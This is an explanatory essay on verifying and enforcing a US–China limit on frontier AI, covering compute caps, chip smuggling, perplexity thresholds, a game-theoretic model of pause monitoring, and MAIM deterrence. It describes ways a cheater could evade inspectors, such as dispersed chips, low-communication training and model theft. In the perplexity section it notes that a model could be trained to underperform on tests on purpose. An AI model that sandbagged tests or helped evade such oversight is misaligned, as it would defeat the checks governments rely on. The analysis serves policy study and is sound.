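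Better algorithms are the most serious problem for a limit based on chips. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for six years, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP would take about 1.4 × 10^24, and 1,000 hidden chips could train it in 40 days. After three years, the largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one. Some advances also come all at once, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

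MIRI would ban the research. Plan A instead tries to get most of its progress from additional chips, so that fewer new ideas can leak to a secret project. Yet it would also require companies to publish their methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports that policy because outsiders could then learn which developments are dangerous. When the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one critic objected that open publication could lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances, and to place Chinese researchers in American laboratories and American researchers in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the most efficient methods and could secretly use them.

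Which side of this dispute is right depends on how much research relies on large experiments. If most new methods emerge only from tests on thousands of chips, monitoring the chips will also slow the research. If a few people can find new methods with pencil and paper, neither publication nor secrecy offers much protection.

A cheater could also spread the chips out. A thousand H100s divided into groups of 16 would occupy 63 sites, each using about as much power as one 22-kilowatt car charger. MIRI's draft forbids joining small clusters for a single task, but inspectors would struggle to detect this from outside the sites, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for suspicious buildings.

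Splitting training across distant sites slows it down, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. An update for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is about a terabyte. Sending it over a link of 10 megabytes a second takes 28 hours, and the chips might need a new update every ten seconds. Inspectors could slow training at declared sites in the same way, by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Ordinary training would become thousands of times slower, but answers to users would still get through because they are short.

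But researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Suppose the chips compress each update a hundredfold and exchange updates only after every five minutes of computing. Sending an update then takes about 17 minutes, and training is roughly four times slower instead of thousands of times slower. It is unclear how well these methods work for the largest models, so a limit on connections that looks safe today might not be safe in a few years.

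A thief who copies a finished model needs no training site. The copy would run on far fewer chips than the original took to train, and a further training run of 10^23 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for only three days. Plan A proposes guarding the data centres closely, searching everyone who leaves and keeping outgoing connections so slow that copying a model would take decades. For a one-terabyte model, that means less than two kilobytes a second. A research site might manage with so little, but a site that answers millions of customers could not, and would have to check that its outgoing traffic contained only genuine answers. These measures don't help with models that developers have already released to the public, and MIRI's draft can only restrict how much further people may train them.

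Smuggling already makes AI chips hard to track. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. If they were all H100s and worked together, 140,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in seven months. Smuggled chips typically travel through shell companies and resellers in third countries, which leave few reliable records. Inspectors could find many of these chips if China declared them, but China would have to admit how it got them. An amnesty for past smuggling would probably make a first declaration more honest.

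Supporters of an agreement can reply that smuggling would become harder once both governments promised to prevent it. Beijing now has no duty to enforce American export rules. Under either plan, inspectors would watch the chip factories in both countries, so a buyer without a licence would have to bribe or deceive people on both sides. But a government could still build up a secret stock of chips before signing, when no one would be counting them.

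Inspections could expose trade and military secrets, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies here too. A developer's training code may be worth billions of dollars, and a record of users' questions could reveal almost anything. Several of the proposed devices would show inspectors only whether the work matched the declaration, much as the neutron detector counted warheads without revealing their design. Secrets are harder to protect when jobs are rerun, because the other side's inspectors must be able to trust a machine that handles the original code and data. Plan A's publication rule would remove the problem for training methods, but not for customers' data.

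Military computing is harder to verify. If armed forces could exempt their own data centres, a government could train a forbidden model in one of them. Without that exemption, Chinese inspectors would have to enter sites that do work for the Pentagon, and American inspectors would have to enter their Chinese equivalents. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) identifies severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A cap on large training runs avoids those obstacles because it does not cover the weapons themselves, so it would not limit most autonomous drones.

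### Measuring what models can do

A limit on compute only indirectly limits what AI can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that might allow a more direct limit. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported the proposal the next day.

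The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

log-perplexity = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N.

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

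OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for its own models, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki wrote that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged once newer models scored below 0.8, and he expected further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. They might, for example, need a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a current practice that Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

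On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They addressed the proposal to AI companies, so it includes no way for governments to check each other.

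The scores may not be comparable between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −90 for each. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their scores are 0.75 and 0.60, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Developers could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead. But they would still have to agree on the test passages, and American and Chinese models might rank differently on English and Chinese text.

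Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, raised deeper objections. Kaplan gave Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. Companies would then have an incentive to improve what the limit didn't cover, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile once SALT had limited launchers.

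The best argument for using perplexity as the measure is that it improves predictably with more compute. A developer can estimate a large model's perplexity from smaller models and track it during training, so it could stop before reaching the limit. Perplexity also reflects some of the improvement in algorithms that a cap on compute misses.

Gaming the tests would be a bigger problem in an agreement between the United States and China than it is between companies. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that they were testing a country's best model and that nobody had trained it to predict badly on purpose. They would still have to find the chips, because they couldn't test a hidden model. MIRI's draft limits compute, which inspectors can check before training begins, and has the technical body test models below the cap to see how quickly methods are improving. If those models became too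 capable, the body could lower the cap.

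## Enforcing a limit on AI: response time, threats and withdrawal

Inspectors can report a secret training run, but they cannot stop it. A government considering breaking an AI limit therefore has to fear only what its rival would do after finding out. The rival might restart its own AI programme or try to disable the cheater's. Either response must come before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

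### A leader, a follower and a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which the rival responds by restarting. A leader has the most capable AI, and a follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

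If the leader stops, the simplest version of the model gives the number of months the follower needs to catch up as

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose diffusion starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research and closes 13.2 per cent of the gap a month. Then T is 1.59/0.132, or 12 months. The leader can therefore stop for about twice as long as its six-month lead suggests.

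During an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that both keep adding chips and that compute doubles every six months. Compute therefore quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that began a year into the pause would start out twice as fast as one that began on the first day. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.61 months after a year, and 5.74 months after two years. An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

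### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan gives each country the same payoffs.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the most powerful AI, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race.

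Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a cheater. If the rival has w months to respond, the chance of exposing the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). An exposed cheater ends up in a race worth 1.0, while one that escapes gets 3.2. Since keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, cheating brings no gain if the chance of escape is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 per cent. This requires m to be at least 0.383/w.

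Monitoring costs each country 27 for each unit of m. A country gains 1.5 by pausing together with its rival instead of racing, so it will not pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement can therefore work only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating:

0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, or w ≥ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time sets the response window, if the leader can restart immediately.

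| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 18.9, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0.

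Even when this monitoring works as a deterrent, it would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a government that cheats anyway in time. To raise that to 90 per cent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need 0.192 findings a month. This would cost each of them about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that wanted to be nearly certain of catching a cheater would therefore refuse an agreement that looks sound in the model.

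### What would make the agreement last longer

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
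| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never pays |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never pays |

If monitoring costs half as much, cheating stops being a danger while cooperation is still worthwhile. In the example, the pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before it ended.

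In the main example, the follower learns about safety more slowly than the leader. If the agreement required both countries to do the same safety research, and inspectors verified it, cooperation would become safer. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10 per cent risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

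Equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating because neither starts with a lead. A country that cheats moves ahead at once, and the other can only try to respond before that lead is large enough to matter. Cheap monitoring is therefore most valuable between equals, where it can determine whether an agreement is possible.

All these dates depend on compute growing during the pause. If the treaty also stopped both countries from adding chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay constant. But companies use the same chips to serve their customers, so a freeze on chips would cost both economies much more than a halt in research.

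### What the model leaves out

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. The direction of change deserves more confidence: if chips keep accumulating, a pause becomes easier to break and harder to police.

Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore dangerous in this example only if a temporary lead is itself useful, perhaps for a cyberattack or a military operation.

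The rival's threat to restart also has to be believable. It is with the payoffs above, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower win than restart. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperating is the better choice from then until month 10.4. The governments that most want a pause because they fear AI may therefore be the least able to enforce it by threatening to resume.

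In the model, findings are always true and public, so neither side has to decide what to do about an ambiguous report. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The model leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn a country's other secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk could easily change the result. If the loss of secrets raised the cost of monitoring by three quarters, cooperation would not be worthwhile even at the start.

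### How large the gap between the United States and China is

Gan's six-month gap is close to recent measurements, which range from about three to eight months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

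In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the result. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

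Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to American models. It matched one of them on one index within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but on another index it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best American models. On three hacking tests, it matched an American model released four months earlier, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

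The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best closed models with models that anyone can download, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. The downloadable models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. Percentages can also mislead, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, as Business Today (2026) reported.

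Gan's follower differs from China most in compute. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, which would give China about 14 per cent as much as America. In Gan's model, China's own research would then run at 38 per cent of the American speed.

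Gan's equations give the longest response window the United States could have against such a rival. The table below uses the payoffs and monitoring cost from the main example and leaves out diffusion, which would shorten every window.

| China's lag | Longest possible window at the start | Latest month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.1 months | Never pays |
| 6 months | 9.9 months | 8 |
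| 8 months | 11.8 months | 12 |

Wang's ratio is an essayist's estimate, and the model starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI, so the gap may have changed by then. But if these figures are roughly right, a pause between the United States and China would last less than two years unless monitoring were cheaper than Gan assumes or compute stopped growing.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

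Some strategists would rely on a threat instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that if a rival was building a superintelligence that could leave a government defenceless, that government would try to disable the project, covertly at first and by force as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They thought this standoff already existed, and wanted governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke them and by building data centres far from cities.

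The threat to disable a rival's project could work where restarting one's own would not. A country that can carry out the threat does not have to catch up with its rival, so the threat is available to a country that is far behind as well as to equals. It also does not require a signed agreement.

As Hatz notes, the name and the logic come from mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers that can each retaliate after a nuclear first strike. The two threats differ in ways that affect stability.

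| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must detect | A missile attack, which satellites and radar can pick up within minutes | A research effort inside data centres that also do ordinary work |
| The red line | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, which has no obvious starting point |
| When the government acts | After the rival has attacked | Before the rival has harmed anyone |
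| What makes the threat effective | The government's own weapons can survive a first strike | The rival's project remains vulnerable |

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government might miss a project that advanced quickly or needed little compute, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. False alarms could be common. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a real bid in a given year, and spies would detect it 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. Only about one alarm in four would then be real.

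Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information and that large AI projects are hard to hide from determined spies because they involve big data centres and many employees. This is a good answer for projects of the present size, but it is weaker if better algorithms let a small, hidden site do the same work.

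David Abecassis of MIRI, who helped write its draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line has to be clear and early enough for rivals to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors had pointed to the stage at which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves with little human help. But companies already use AI for a growing part of their research, so a government would have to decide how much automation was too much. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. Nuclear powers leave some red lines vague, though they rarely have to judge whether a rival's research has crossed one.

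Carrying out the threat could also provoke retaliation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), partly because attacks on a rival's AI projects could escalate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each would have to consider how the other might respond to an attack on its most valuable companies. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, suggest that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because if fear of retaliation keeps everyone from attacking data centres, it also protects a government that is using its data centres to seek dominance.

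Nuclear history gives little reason to expect great powers to carry out such threats against each other. For four years, the United States could have attacked the Soviet bomb programme without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it did not. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow, which was not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then put more effort into its secret programme to enrich uranium. If attacks on AI projects had the same effect, developers would hide their data centres and the threat would become less effective over time. Gan cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's related point that technological advances can make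 deterrence temporary.

Governments might well attempt sabotage if they were frightened enough, so MAIM is plausible as a warning. It is less convincing as a substitute for an agreement, because a government that wanted to avoid an attack would need a way to prove that it was not seeking dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended more transparency, including AI-assisted inspections. Those inspectors would face most of the problems of treaty inspectors, but without an agreed definition of what the other side may do.

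### How an agreement would end

A government may also leave an agreement lawfully because the agreement has done its job or because circumstances have changed. Finke looked at how eight international agreements provide for this, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one. None defined the conditions that would fulfil its purpose and end its restrictions. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave, as these six do.

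| Agreement | Term | Notice a member must give |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | None stated | One year, after the first three years |
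| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | One year, but a member at war stays bound until the war ends |

Arms control treaties can work without defining success because nobody expects nuclear or biological weapons to become harmless. Most supporters of a limit on AI, however, want to lift it once developers know how to build more capable systems safely. Without an agreed test of safety, one government could declare the problem solved while the other wanted to keep the limit, and each would suspect the other of seeking an advantage.

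Finke judges tests for lifting the limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily everyone can see that a country has met them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed end date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is much more relevant, but experts disagree on how to measure it. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, because systems that are safe below the limit might not be safe above it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

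Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. The model for this is the ozone convention of 1985, which mainly committed its members to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke would instead apply the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

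The governments would still have to agree on those conditions in the fifth year, and a country that wanted to resume could let the agreement lapse simply by refusing. Finke also warns that companies expecting it to lapse would prepare to expand before the limit ended. Those preparations might look much like a breakout, and inspectors would have to decide which of them the treaty allowed.

One advantage of a shorter term is that, in Gan's model, a cheater gains nothing if the pause ends before it can catch up. Two governments could therefore agree to pause for six months at a time and renew. But this protects the leader only if it resumes work when a pause ends. If the leader renews without having noticed the cheating, the cheater gets another six months.

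Finke would also let a member leave early, after four months' notice, if extraordinary events made the agreement too dangerous for it. This is mainly meant for cases where a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. No one has yet built one in less than four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. The notice period is fairly short. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a notice period of four months or less. If every country able to develop frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

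Four months helps only if the member notices the construction at once and the outsider cannot build faster. The clause would also do little to restrain a member that wanted to dominate the others. Such a member would rather cheat without warning than give its rivals four months to prepare. It would have a reason to withdraw openly only if it expected inspectors to catch it within a few months.
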